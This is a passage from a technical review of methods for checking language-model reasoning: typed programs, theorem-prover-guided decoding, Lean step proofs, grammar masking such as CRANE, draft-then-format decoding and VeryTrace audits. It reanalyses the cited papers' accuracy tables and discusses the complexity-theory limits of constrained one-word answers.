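Perrier gives an example like the second row. Someone spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the model labels the 60 as a count. The total of $940 is right, but one of the two operations has inconsistent units, so the strict gate rejects the program. A program with five operations and one such fault would pass, because 4/5 meets the 0.80 threshold. The same fault can therefore cause a short program to be rejected but not a longer one. A checker that followed Necula's model would reject any program with an invalid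 step.

### Testing the headline result

Perrier tested the method on 199 GSM8K questions. Voting over certified runs gave the right answer to 69.8% of the questions with the relaxed gate and 54.3% with the strict gate. A baseline that also sampled three answers per question reached 19.6%.

In that baseline, GPT-5 was asked for an answer without any reasoning, so we can't tell the benefit of types from the benefit of working through the problem. Results for older models suggest how much working through the problem matters. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that with one ordinary chain of thought, GPT-4o got 95.0% of GSM8K questions right and Llama 3.1 8B got 85.4%. These may not be the same questions Perrier used, but both models did far better than his baseline and better than his certified system.

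Perrier's own runs provide a fairer comparison. With the relaxed gate, 511 of 586 accepted runs were right (87.2%), as were 251 of 614 rejected runs (40.9%). Without any filter, typed programs were therefore right in 762 of 1,200 runs (63.5%). Most of the 50-point gain over the baseline seems to come from letting GPT-5 write out its steps, and only about six points from filtering and voting. This estimate is rough because 63.5% is a share of runs, while the 69.8% reached with filtering and voting is a share of questions.

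The paper doesn't explain how it reached 1,200 runs. Three samples for each of 199 questions would make only 597. The 586 accepted runs came from only 140 questions, an average of more than four each, so some questions must have had more than three runs. Six runs on each of 200 questions would make 1,200, but that is a guess. The paper also reports only 35.7% accuracy for voting over all runs without certification. This is hard to reconcile with 63.5% of runs being right, unless wrong runs on the same question usually agreed with each other or the test used different runs.

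The accuracy figures also count abstentions as wrong answers. Separating them gives a different picture of the method.

| Gate | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 139 | 1 | 59 |
| Strict | 108 | 4 | 87 |

Under the relaxed gate, the system answered 140 questions and got 139 right. This is the paper's best evidence for the method, but the headline figure doesn't show it. The strict gate did slightly worse, with four errors in 112 answers, even though its individual accepted runs were right more often. The difference between the gates' error rates is too small to mean much.

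Whether abstention is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −c, and no answer is worth 0. The answer from a randomly chosen rejected run is then worth 0.409 − 0.591c on average, which is negative once c exceeds about 0.69. Withholding these answers therefore makes sense even if a mistake does somewhat less harm than a right answer does good. If mistakes do little harm, the user loses many right answers for little benefit.

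The results don't show that types are the best way to decide when to abstain, because Perrier doesn't report a comparison with a system that uses ordinary chains of thought and abstains when its samples disagree. He also mentions that GPT-5's outputs were often cut short. A truncated program would probably have neither a path to an answer nor the right answer, so part of the gap between accepted and rejected runs may come from filtering out incomplete ones.

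### LogicGuide: allowing only valid inferences

Perrier's software mostly filters programs after the model has written them. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system, LogicGuide, that prevents invalid steps in advance. It combines constrained decoding with Peano, a theorem-proving system that can list every inference available in one step. The model first writes the question's assumptions and goal in formal notation. When it opens an inference block, Peano lists what follows from the assumptions and earlier inferences, and constrained decoding blocks everything else. The model then restates the chosen inference in ordinary language and continues.

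The set of allowed strings changes after every step, so this mask can enforce logical validity as well as syntax. It can't ensure that the formal assumptions match the question or that the model chooses useful inferences, and the models sometimes made a series of valid steps that never reached the goal.

The team tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B, all now very old, on true-or-false questions that required up to five steps. With LogicGuide, the two GPT models were almost always right on the PrOntoQA dataset, and their accuracy on the ProofWriter dataset rose from chance to about 80%. LLaMA did worse on ProofWriter with LogicGuide than without it, because it often formalised the assumptions inconsistently, for example by giving the same relation two different names.

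These formalisation errors usually left the model unable to prove anything, and guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions. When these models ran out of possible inferences, they declined to answer 78% of the time, although the prompt had no example of declining. Without the tool, only GPT-3.5 Turbo ever declined, in 9% of its predictions. An abstention is more informative to the user than a guess, which has an even chance of being right on these questions.

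The ordinary language around the certified steps can still contain errors. In one problem with made-up rules, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam, a snake, is a sheep. It then wrote that this contradicted Sam being a snake, and stopped.

Certificates also helped with training. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on its own solutions to PrOntoQA problems, then tested it on new ones. Training on unguided solutions with the right answer brought no meaningful improvement, because many had reached that answer by luck. Training on all guided solutions with the right answer raised accuracy from 72% to 80%, and using only certified ones raised it to as much as 86%. Checking each step can filter out lucky guesses that checking only the final answer would miss.

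These datasets suit the method well. The rules in PrOntoQA are simple, regular sentences, such as "Every dog is a mammal", which are easy to translate into logic.

### Safe: proving each step in Lean

Safe, a system by Liu and colleagues, lets the model reason in ordinary language and formalises each step afterwards. It divides a solution into steps and has GPT-4o write a Lean statement that would justify each one. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, then tries up to 16 times to prove the statement, and Lean checks each attempt. In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount. The Lean statement assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, and concludes that the original price is 36.

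This type is much more informative than ℚ → ℚ, because only a derivation of 36 from the two assumptions can satisfy it. Lean can also express claims that Perrier's language can't, such as that a number is divisible by three if its digits add up to a multiple of three.

Each step ends in one of four states: it needed no verification, its formalisation failed, its proof succeeded or its proof failed. A very small neural network scores the solution from the sequence of states alone. Safe multiplies a weighted version of this score by one from a process reward model, a neural network trained to estimate whether a partial solution is likely to lead to the right answer. It then picks the highest-scoring of five solutions. The table shows the percentage of right answers on MATH-500, a set of high-school mathematics problems.

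| Model | One solution | Best reward model alone | Lean states alone | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1 | 34.7 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 40.8 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 |

Although the Lean states give each step only one of four labels, selecting solutions with them worked almost as well as using reward models that read the full text. But adding the states to a reward model helped only slightly. Liu and colleagues also tried combining two reward models without formal checks, and Safe beat the best such combination by only 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Each step required about seven proof attempts on average.

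Safe also locates errors less reliably than its design suggests. The pencil checker recomputes each result, so a mismatch proves that the line is wrong. In Safe, a failed proof can mean that the step is wrong, that GPT-4o mistranslated it, or that the prover stopped too soon. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 became valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 25,017 of those. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose proofs failed. A valid step can belong to a solution that goes wrong elsewhere, so these figures may understate how well the checks identify bad steps. Still, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that noise prevents the system from scoring individual steps precisely.

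Newer systems try to reduce this noise. Before trying to prove each Lean statement, *HERMES* (2025) translates it back into ordinary language and has a model check whether the meaning has changed. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks each step with a logic solver while the model is still reasoning, records the verdicts in an audit log, and uses them to guide the search for the next step. Both also rely on a language model as a judge, so a user has to trust that model as well as the formal checker.

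### How much reasoning can be typed

The main objection to this view is that much reasoning doesn't fit a formal language. Perrier's own results give this some support. He describes a "typed reasoning gradient" with four levels. At the lowest, software can't extract any operations from the text. At the second, it can extract operations, but they don't form a valid path to the answer. At the third, valid paths cover only part of the reasoning. At the highest, a complete typed path connects the premises to the conclusion. He reports that about 40–60% of correct answers reach the highest level, and suggests that the rest rely on implicit steps, common sense or computation that can't be divided into typed parts. Similarly, 471 of the 762 correct runs (62%) passed his strict gate.

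This ceiling is probably due more to Perrier's system than to reasoning in general. GSM8K solutions consist mostly of basic arithmetic, which his language can express, so it should be possible to write a correct program for nearly every question. He also reports that early versions of his software mislabelled steps, and that correcting this significantly improved both evidence validity and path existence. With better software and a more reliable model, the system might certify many more of these answers. But the ceiling could be lower in subjects where the reasoning is less like arithmetic.

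Perrier proposes richer type systems that cover uncertainty and modal logic, the logic of what is possible or necessary. He also suggests learning rule schemas from chains of thought, turning partly typed reasoning into complete proofs, and connecting the method to proof assistants. He doesn't test these remedies, but work on other systems suggests how well two of them might work.

Poesia and colleagues extended LogicGuide with rules for what is permitted, required or forbidden, then wrote 60 problems about managing calendars. LogicGuide raised GPT-3's accuracy from 61.6% to 80.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 66.7% to 78.3%. A richer logic can therefore let a checker handle a new subject, at least when the problems have a clear logical structure.

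Proof assistants can express far more, but models may struggle to use them. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) trained a model to follow each chain of thought with a complete Lean proof. Only 13.77% of its attempts on one set of logic problems earned the reward for a verified proof, and 4.35% on a harder set. Most of the proofs that passed consisted of a single automated command, so they provided almost no information about the individual steps. Accuracy was also lower than with training on final answers alone. The paper instead has the model write simpler structured steps, closer to Perrier's small language than to full Lean, and uses other software to verify them.

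Some reasoning may be hard to express in any of these languages. Poesia and colleagues say that ordinary language is often too ambiguous to represent faithfully in logic, and expect the approach to work best in fields with a more regular structure, such as law. For ReClor, a set of questions from graduate admissions exams, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on certified solutions to simpler problems rather than trying to formalise the questions. This raised its score from 52.5% to 65%, compared with 58.3% after training on uncertified solutions. The model answered the ReClor questions in ordinary language, so those answers were not certified.

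## The case for reasoning freely and constraining only the final program

Reasoning that is hard to formalise can still end in a program that is easy to formalise. Someone might solve the pencil problem by picturing the boxes, making a false start and trying again, and then write down `3 * 12 - 7`. An interpreter needs only that expression to compute 29, however the person arrived at it.

On this view, a grammar should apply only to the part of the output that a tool will read. A model does much of its computing by writing text, so it needs to write its intermediate steps freely. Applying a grammar to those steps can only remove options, and it doesn't help the solver or interpreter, which never reads them. The view also draws on the argument for small checkers. If a proof is valid no matter how someone found it, the search for it doesn't need rules.

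### Earlier pipelines: the model writes and a tool computes

The division of labour predates most of the methods discussed so far. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) had Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, write Python programs to answer numerical questions, and an interpreter ran them. They point out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right, a problem that a Python loop avoids in a few lines.

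On GSM8K, Codex got 71.6% of questions right with programs and 63.1% with chains of thought. Adding a calculator to the chains of thought raised that score only to 65.4%. The gap was wider on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports with large numbers, where programs scored 64.5% and chains of thought 40.4%. Across seven datasets, programs scored about 12 percentage points higher on average than chains of thought.

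In one of their tests, Codex's GSM8K score fell from 71.6% to 45.8% when it wrote only the final equation instead of a program with intermediate steps. The steps that helped were lines of the program itself, such as `total = boxes * each`. Replacing the meaningful variable names with `a`, `b` and `c` also lowered the score, to 60.2%. When the prompt contained no examples, the researchers lowered the probability of the `#` token, which starts a Python comment, because the model tended to reason in comments instead of in code. These results support writing out the steps, but they are as consistent with Perrier's approach as with the one in this section.

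In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), the language model describes the problem in one of four formal languages, and a solver draws the conclusion. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, the model gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and writes "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" as `blue_book > yellow_book`. The solver searches for positions that satisfy all the constraints. If it returns an error, the model uses the error message to revise its formulas.

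The prompt described each language, but no mask forced the model to follow it. GPT-4's formulas ran every time on puzzles about ordering objects. They ran for only 79.9% of questions in FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, and for 32.6% of analytical questions from a law school admission test. Returning error messages to the model raised these shares to 85.8% and 39.8%. Accuracy on the formulas that ran did not improve, because an error message helps the model write a formula that runs, but not necessarily one that represents the problem correctly.

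When the formulas didn't run, the system fell back on an ordinary chain of thought. Without the revisions, it answered 78.9% of FOLIO questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for chain of thought alone. On PrOntoQA, which uses simple made-up rules, it did worse than chain of thought alone, with 83.2% correct compared with 98.8%.

OpenAI has long since replaced these models, but the problem of invalid programs led naturally to masking. A mask would have made every completed formula parse. But a mask applied from the first token would have forced the model to start writing the formula before working out what it should contain.

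### Why a one-word answer limits what a model can compute

Banerjee and colleagues prove that this can be a loss of computing power. Their example is graph reachability, such as whether a traveller can get from city s to city t given a list of one-way flights between cities. The answer is yes or no, so a designer might use the grammar `Answer → yes | no`. If each word is one token, the model has to answer in a single step.

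Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers to choose each token. A longer list of flights gives every layer more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers. This is a problem because a route can have any number of flights, and where the traveller can go next depends on where the earlier flights led.

Circuit complexity makes this limit precise. A threshold gate receives several bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1. For example, one gate can compute whether a majority of n votes are yes. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The version used here also requires that a single procedure, using very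 little memory, can build the circuit for every input length. Otherwise, someone could build the answers to an undecidable problem into the circuits.

Banerjee and colleagues start from a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal. It shows that a threshold circuit of some fixed depth C can compute a transformer's next token, provided the transformer has a fixed number of layers and the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The rest of the proof is short:

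1. If a grammar allows only finitely many outputs, there is a longest one, with N tokens.
2. The mask multiplies the scores by a precomputed list of ones and zeros, so a circuit of fixed depth can still compute each step.
3. Stacking the circuits for at most N steps gives a depth of about N × C, which doesn't depend on the length of the question.

Everything the model can compute under such a grammar is therefore in TC0, but reachability probably isn't. Reachability belongs to NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve if it is allowed to guess and its memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. It can guess a route one flight at a time, storing only the current city and the number of flights so far, each of which takes about 20 bits for a million cities.

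Reachability is also NL-complete, which means that a simple procedure can turn any problem in NL into a reachability question. If TC0 contained reachability, TC0 and NL would therefore be equal. Complexity theorists widely believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer every reachability question when it may write only yes or no.

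The theorem concerns lists of unlimited length. A real model may do well with ten cities, and the theorem doesn't predict how often it will fail with a thousand.

### How "reasoning, then answer" restores the lost power

The remedy is to put a stretch of reasoning before the answer. Banerjee and colleagues construct it with a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes by fixed rules. A single symbol can record one step of the machine: its state, what it writes and which way it moves. Each machine needs only finitely many of these symbols, γ₁ to γₗ. The new grammar looks like this, with Answer standing for the original one:

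```
Output    → Reasoning Answer
Reasoning → Step Reasoning | Step
Step      → γ₁ | γ₂ | … | γₗ
```

Another result by Merrill and Sabharwal implies that, for any Turing machine, some transformer with a fixed number of layers can write one such symbol per step and then give the machine's answer. The transformer's output already fits the grammar, so the mask leaves it unchanged. If the machine finishes in a number of steps polynomial in the input length, so does the transformer, and that is more than enough steps for reachability.

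A less abstract grammar shows why the extra text helps. Suppose the flights are s→a, a→b and c→t. The model could list every city the traveller can reach:

```
reach(s); reach(a); reach(b); done; no
```

To add a city, the model only has to find a flight from a listed city to an unlisted one, which it can do by checking all the flights in parallel. The list stores the result of each step and can grow as long as the question requires.

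This argument shows that a model needs room for intermediate steps, but not that it must be free to write them in any form. The construction takes every step from a fixed list of symbols, which is much stricter than ordinary language. Perrier's typed programs can also grow without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't count against constraining every step with a grammar, as long as the grammar can express the necessary steps.

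The limit on computing power also covers only finite languages, and Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether something similar holds for infinite ones. The grammar in their word-problem experiments allows expressions of any length, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those experiments. The positive result shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training would produce one.

### How CRANE switches the mask on and off

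A practical system can't know in advance which Turing machine a question calls for. CRANE, the algorithm that Banerjee and colleagues propose, leaves the reasoning unconstrained and uses two delimiters, such as `<<` and `>>`, to mark where the grammar applies. With this method, a model might answer the pencil problem as follows:

```
The boxes hold <<3 * 12>> pencils. After 7 are gone,
<<3 * 12 - 7>> are left.
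```

The software starts with the mask off and a pointer at the beginning of the model's output. Before each token, it looks for `<<` in the text after the pointer. Once it finds one, it sends the parser all the text from `<<` onward and blocks any token that can't continue a valid expression followed by `>>`. When the expression closes, the software moves the pointer to the end of the text. The mask then stays off until the model writes another `<<`, so the model can write valid expressions during its reasoning as well as at the end.

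The model learns to write the delimiters from the prompt and its examples, but nothing forces it to write them. A model using CRANE can therefore stop without ever opening a constrained expression, even though the theoretical grammar requires an answer after the reasoning.

The first test used GSM-Symbolic, which replaces the names and numbers in school word problems with variables. The model must write an expression, and a solver checks whether it is equivalent to the correct one. The table shows the percentage of right answers for six of the nine models.

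| Model | Expression only, no mask | Expression only, mask | Free chain of thought | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

When the models wrote only an expression, adding the mask changed accuracy by −1 to +5 points across all nine, so the mask itself did little harm here. The constrained models did worse than CRANE mainly because they had no chance to reason.

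CRANE's advantage over free reasoning comes from producing more valid final expressions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 94% were valid under CRANE, compared with 82% after a free chain of thought. In the vehicle-hire problem, for instance, the model reasoning freely called a time function that the grammar doesn't include, while CRANE led to a correct expression. CRANE also blocked variables that the question didn't define, so some of the gain may come from that rule rather than the grammar.

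All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 questions. If so, a three-point lead is a difference of only about three questions.

On FOLIO, the models translated 203 problems into logic for a theorem prover. Llama-3.1-8B got 46.3% right with CRANE, 39.4% with the mask on throughout and 32.0% with free reasoning. The fully constrained model could also reason in ordinary language, because the grammar allowed comments after each formula, so its lower score than CRANE's can't be explained simply by a lack of space to reason. The token limit may have lowered some models' scores. Fully constrained outputs from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 776 tokens under a limit of 800, so many of them probably reached it.

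All of these models are small and old by current standards. The GSM-Symbolic test also stopped every output at 600 tokens, which may have cut off the reasoning of models trained to reason at length, such as QwQ-32B. Most of QwQ-32B's chains of thought probably ended well before the limit, since they averaged only 223 to 238 tokens, perhaps because the eight examples in the prompt were short. With outputs this short, the test gives little evidence of how much CRANE would help a model that reasons for thousands of tokens.

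### Drafting first, then formatting

Some software requires a formal output from the first token, as when an agent calls a tool. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods like CRANE offer no advantage over ordinary masking in such cases. The paper's alternative, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, runs a model twice. In the first run, the model answers the question freely. In the second, a model reads the question and this draft, then writes the whole formal output under a mask. The tool receives only the second output.

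The method aims to raise what they call the feasible mass, the total probability that the model gives to admissible tokens before masking. With y for the text so far and d for the draft, it is

```
α(y; d) = Σ p(v | d, y)   over all v in A(y)
```

Masking changes the model's next-token distribution by a KL divergence of log(1/α), where α is the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens. Suppose the output must start with an opening brace, but the model is more likely to start with "Ok" and gives the brace a probability of 0.02. The divergence is then log 50, or about 3.9. If having the draft in context raises the brace's probability to 0.9, the divergence falls to about 0.1. Reddy and colleagues add these divergences over the whole output and call the total a "projection tax".

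This explanation is incomplete. If every valid output starts with a brace, forcing the brace removes a large share of the model's probability but doesn't change the relative probabilities of valid outputs, so a wrong answer becomes no more likely compared with a right one.

In the paper's own example, a simpler explanation for the draft's benefit is that it contained the solution, though it also raised the feasible mass. The model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and write only the answer in JSON. With ordinary masking, it wrote 27, the value of 2x − 1. With a draft to read, it wrote 14, the correct value of x.

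Reddy and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets and counted an answer only if it was correct and valid. Drafting beat ordinary masking in all 24 comparisons and raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. The largest gains were on GSM8K, where Llama-3.2-1B improved from 15.2% to 39.0% and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 49.4% to 73.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the second run added only about 13% to the total time on MATH-500. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on that dataset, with the unformatted drafts for comparison.

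| Model | Draft alone | Mask alone | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

In practice, the accuracy of the draft limits the accuracy of the final answer. Across the four models tested, the second run turned only 0.2% to 3.3% of wrong drafts into right answers. It kept 72.9% to 83.6% of the right ones, a high loss for a step that only has to reformat a finished solution.

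Part of the gain comes from letting the model write more. When both methods had the same total number of tokens, drafting still helped, but sometimes much less than the main results suggest. With 600 tokens for each method, drafting raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 14.0% to 17.4%. With 900 tokens, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 28.6% to 32.2% and Llama-3.2-1B's from 6.4% to 15.8%.

On GSM8K and MATH-500, the models under ordinary masking also had some room to reason, because the required JSON contained a list of steps in ordinary sentences before the answer. Their poor scores may mean that the format itself makes reasoning worse. *The Format Tax* and experiments with matched prompts address this question more directly.

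Reddy and colleagues also compared their method with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason before it answers. The model scored 63.2% on MATH-500 without a format and 51.2% when a mask applied only to its answer. In the drafting test, where a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote the formatted answer, the score was 62.6%. They take this as evidence for separating the two runs, but both methods left the reasoning free and constrained only the answer, so the result may show only that the DeepSeek model is bad at writing JSON.

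### The reasoning that nobody checks

No checker tests the reasoning if it is left free. Suppose a model writes that three boxes of 12 make 38 pencils, then ends with `<<38 - 7>>`. The expression parses and the interpreter correctly returns 31. In the pencil language, the checker would have recomputed 3 × 12 and found the mistake. Here, the multiplication is in the free text, which the checker doesn't process. A rule that allowed only numbers from the question would catch this mistake, but it would also block legitimate constants, such as the 60 minutes in an hour.

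Conversely, a model may write 38 in its reasoning but end with `<<3 * 12 - 7>>`. The answer is then right and the explanation wrong, and no check reveals this. When a model drafts first, the final program may not follow the draft, so anyone who audits the draft also has to check that the formal output matches it.

How much this matters depends on the final program. If it is a Lean proof of a theorem that people stated themselves, the kernel checks the entire argument, and the discarded reasoning adds nothing to the guarantee. If it is an arithmetic expression, running it only gives its value. The argument for why it answers the question is in the unchecked text, unless a reviewer works it out again.

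Constraining only the final program also leaves less evidence for deciding when to withhold an answer. Perrier's relaxed gate could separate runs that were mostly right from runs that were mostly wrong. With CRANE, 94% of the expressions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were valid on GSM-Symbolic, but only 38% of its answers were right, so most of the valid expressions gave wrong answers.

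## The case for checking calculations by machine and the rest by a second model

The pencil problem contains a multiplication, which an interpreter can check. It also contains an inference that giving pencils away leaves fewer of them, which depends on what the words mean. CRANE can leave both steps unchecked, and Perrier's types cover only the multiplication.

In the mixed approach, the program contains both calculations and reasoning that is hard to formalise. Software runs every calculation it can, and a second language model judges the remaining steps one at a time, each as a small question with stated premises. This checks much more than the final expression and still allows informal reasoning.

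An experiment in *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much reasoning strict formalisation would exclude. The system translates each step of a chain of thought into logic, and a solver tests whether it follows from what came before. "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" follows from "Charlie was born in 2005" only if we add that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Without such added premises, only 0.6% of chains about tax law passed, 2.9% of those about biomedicine and 3.3% of those about simple made-up rules. When a model proposed the missing premises, the shares rose to 15.2%, 25.3% and 45.2%.

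Even then, only 13.2% of the tax-law questions had both a correct answer and a chain that passed, although the model answered 80.0% correctly. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and more chains might pass with a better translator. But the premises that determined whether a chain passed were mostly things people leave unsaid, and the solver could not judge whether they were true. The system can ask a second model to judge them.

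### What a VeryTrace program contains

In VeryTrace, Zhong and colleagues have a second model translate an ordinary chain of thought into a program of this kind. The program opens with the problem's context, which has four parts. *Initial facts* hold at the start and may change, such as a robot's position. *Assumptions* hold throughout, such as "moving north increases the y-coordinate". *Invariant constraints* must hold after every step, such as "the robot never enters a forbidden cell". *Goal constraints* need to hold only at the end, such as "the robot reaches the target".

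The program also keeps a state, a list of variables and their current values. Each step cites its premises, may update the state, and adds a new claim. A COMPUTE step evaluates an expression and records the result. An ASSUME step brings in a premise from the context, a DEDUCE step draws an inference by a named rule, and a CONCLUDE step gives the answer.

DEDUCE steps can use three structured rules. Modus ponens infers B from "if A then B" and A, conjunction joins two claims into one, and transitivity infers x = z from x = y and y = z. Any other inference falls under a fourth, unstructured option called direct deduction. The instructions to the translator use direct deduction in their examples of a robot turning and moving, so it may be common, but Zhong and colleagues don't report how often it appears.

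Verification has four stages, and a program must pass all of them.

| Stage | What it tests | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Each step has the required fields and cites only facts or earlier steps | Fixed rules |
| Constraints | Invariant constraints hold in every state, goal constraints in the last | Fixed rules if the constraint is an executable expression, otherwise a model |
| Steps: COMPUTE | The stated result matches the expression | Fixed rules if the expression can run, otherwise a model |
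| Steps: ASSUME | The assumption is consistent with the context | A model |
| Steps: DEDUCE | The claim follows from the cited premises by the named rule | A model |
| Conclusion | The answer follows from the claims already made | A model |

### Locating and repairing an error

In a simplified version of the format, a faulty solution to the pencil problem could look like this:

```
fact_1  There are 3 boxes.
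fact_2  Each box holds 12 pencils.
fact_3  The person gives 7 pencils away.
state   boxes = 3, each = 12, away = 7
c_1     invariant: away <= boxes * each

step_1  COMPUTE   total = boxes * each   result 38   from fact_1, fact_2
step_2  DEDUCE    Subtract the 7.        direct      from fact_3
step_3  COMPUTE   left = total - away    result 31   from step_1, step_2
step_4  CONCLUDE  31 pencils are left.               from step_3
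```

The structure is sound, and the constraint holds because 7 is less than 36. The software then evaluates `boxes * each` and rejects step 1, because the result is 36 and the program has 38. Step 3 passes because 38 − 7 is 31. The second model should accept step 2, since giving pencils away calls for subtraction. The error report therefore lists only step 1, with both values.

The model that wrote the original reasoning receives the question and this report, and tries again. The system translates the new reasoning and repeats all the checks:

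```
step_1  COMPUTE   total = boxes * each   result 36   from fact_1, fact_2
step_2  DEDUCE    Subtract the 7.        direct      from fact_3
step_3  COMPUTE   left = total - away    result 29   from step_1, step_2
step_4  CONCLUDE  29 pencils are left.               from step_3
```

This version passes, and the system returns 29.

The format can also expose the mistake that no earlier checker could catch. If step 2 read "Add the 7", the auditing model would see that claim alongside the statement that the person gave the pencils away, and could reject it. But this works only if the translation includes such a step. If the program goes straight to `left = total + away`, the software confirms that 36 + 7 is 43, and the final audit might also miss the mistake because its instructions are to assume that all earlier claims are valid.

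### Results on mathematics, planning and kinship

Zhong and colleagues tested VeryTrace on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on 300 trials of planning a robot's route around obstacles on a grid. They also tested it on CLUTRR, which asks how two people in a short story are related. They compared VeryTrace with two methods that rely on a model alone. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions to check its own draft and then corrects the draft. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other method, Natural Program, in which the model numbers its premises, cites them in each step and checks the steps itself. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or successful plans.

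| Task | Model | No verification | Chain-of-Verification | Natural Program | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| | Qwen3-Next-Instruct | 53.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| | Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Planning | Llama-3.3-70B | 8.7 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 36.3 |
| | Qwen3-Next-Instruct | 40.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 78.0 |
| | Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 60.3 | 70.0 | 68.3 | 89.3 |
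| Kinship | Llama-3.3-70B | 36.7 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 61.7 |
| | Qwen3-Next-Instruct | 27.0 | 32.7 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| | Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 36.0 | 70.3 | 58.3 | 70.0 |

The gains for the two weaker models are hard to interpret. Qwen3-Next-Thinking did all the translating and auditing in VeryTrace, whichever model wrote the reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B went from solving one AIME problem to solving eight, but its auditor could solve 25 by itself. Some of the gains may have come from the auditor's mathematical ability, by way of its error reports, and had little to do with the formal language.

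The rows for Qwen3-Next-Thinking give a fairer comparison because the same model did everything in all four columns. The strongest result is in planning, where the score rose from 60.3% to 89.3%. The AIME gain is only two problems, from 25 to 27, and Chain-of-Verification solved 26. On kinship, VeryTrace and Chain-of-Verification were nearly level. The stated sample is 1,048 kinship questions, but the percentages fit a sample of 300, in which case the two methods differ by one question.

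VeryTrace also runs up to five rounds of checking and revision, with many model calls in each. Zhong and colleagues don't compare the methods at equal compute, so some of the planning gain may come from extra attempts.

### What the machine checks add

To find out how much the machine checks matter, Zhong and colleagues replaced the checks on constraints and calculations with model audits. The table shows the results for Qwen3-Next-Thinking. The first column comes from the main experiment, and we averaged the planning scores over three grid sizes.

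| Task | No verification | Model audits only | Machine checks and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Planning | 60.3 | 86.7 | 90.3 |
| Kinship | 36.0 | 67.9 | 69.4 |

On AIME, audits alone brought no improvement, although the difference is again two problems. On planning, audits alone produced about 26 of the 30 points gained. The machine checks made no difference on small grids, where audits alone succeeded in 99 of 100 trials and the full system in 98. Adding the checks raised successes from 84 to 91 on medium grids and from 77 to 82 on large ones, as one would expect if a model loses track of the robot's position over a long plan.

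The full system also relies on models more than its design suggests. On AIME, software checked 80.7% of COMPUTE steps but only 10.8% of constraints. On planning, it checked 62% to 71% of COMPUTE steps and 36% to 43% of constraints, depending on grid size. On kinship, it checked 2.8% of COMPUTE steps and 0.8% of constraints, so a model made nearly all the judgements. This probably explains why VeryTrace had no advantage over Chain-of-Verification on that task.

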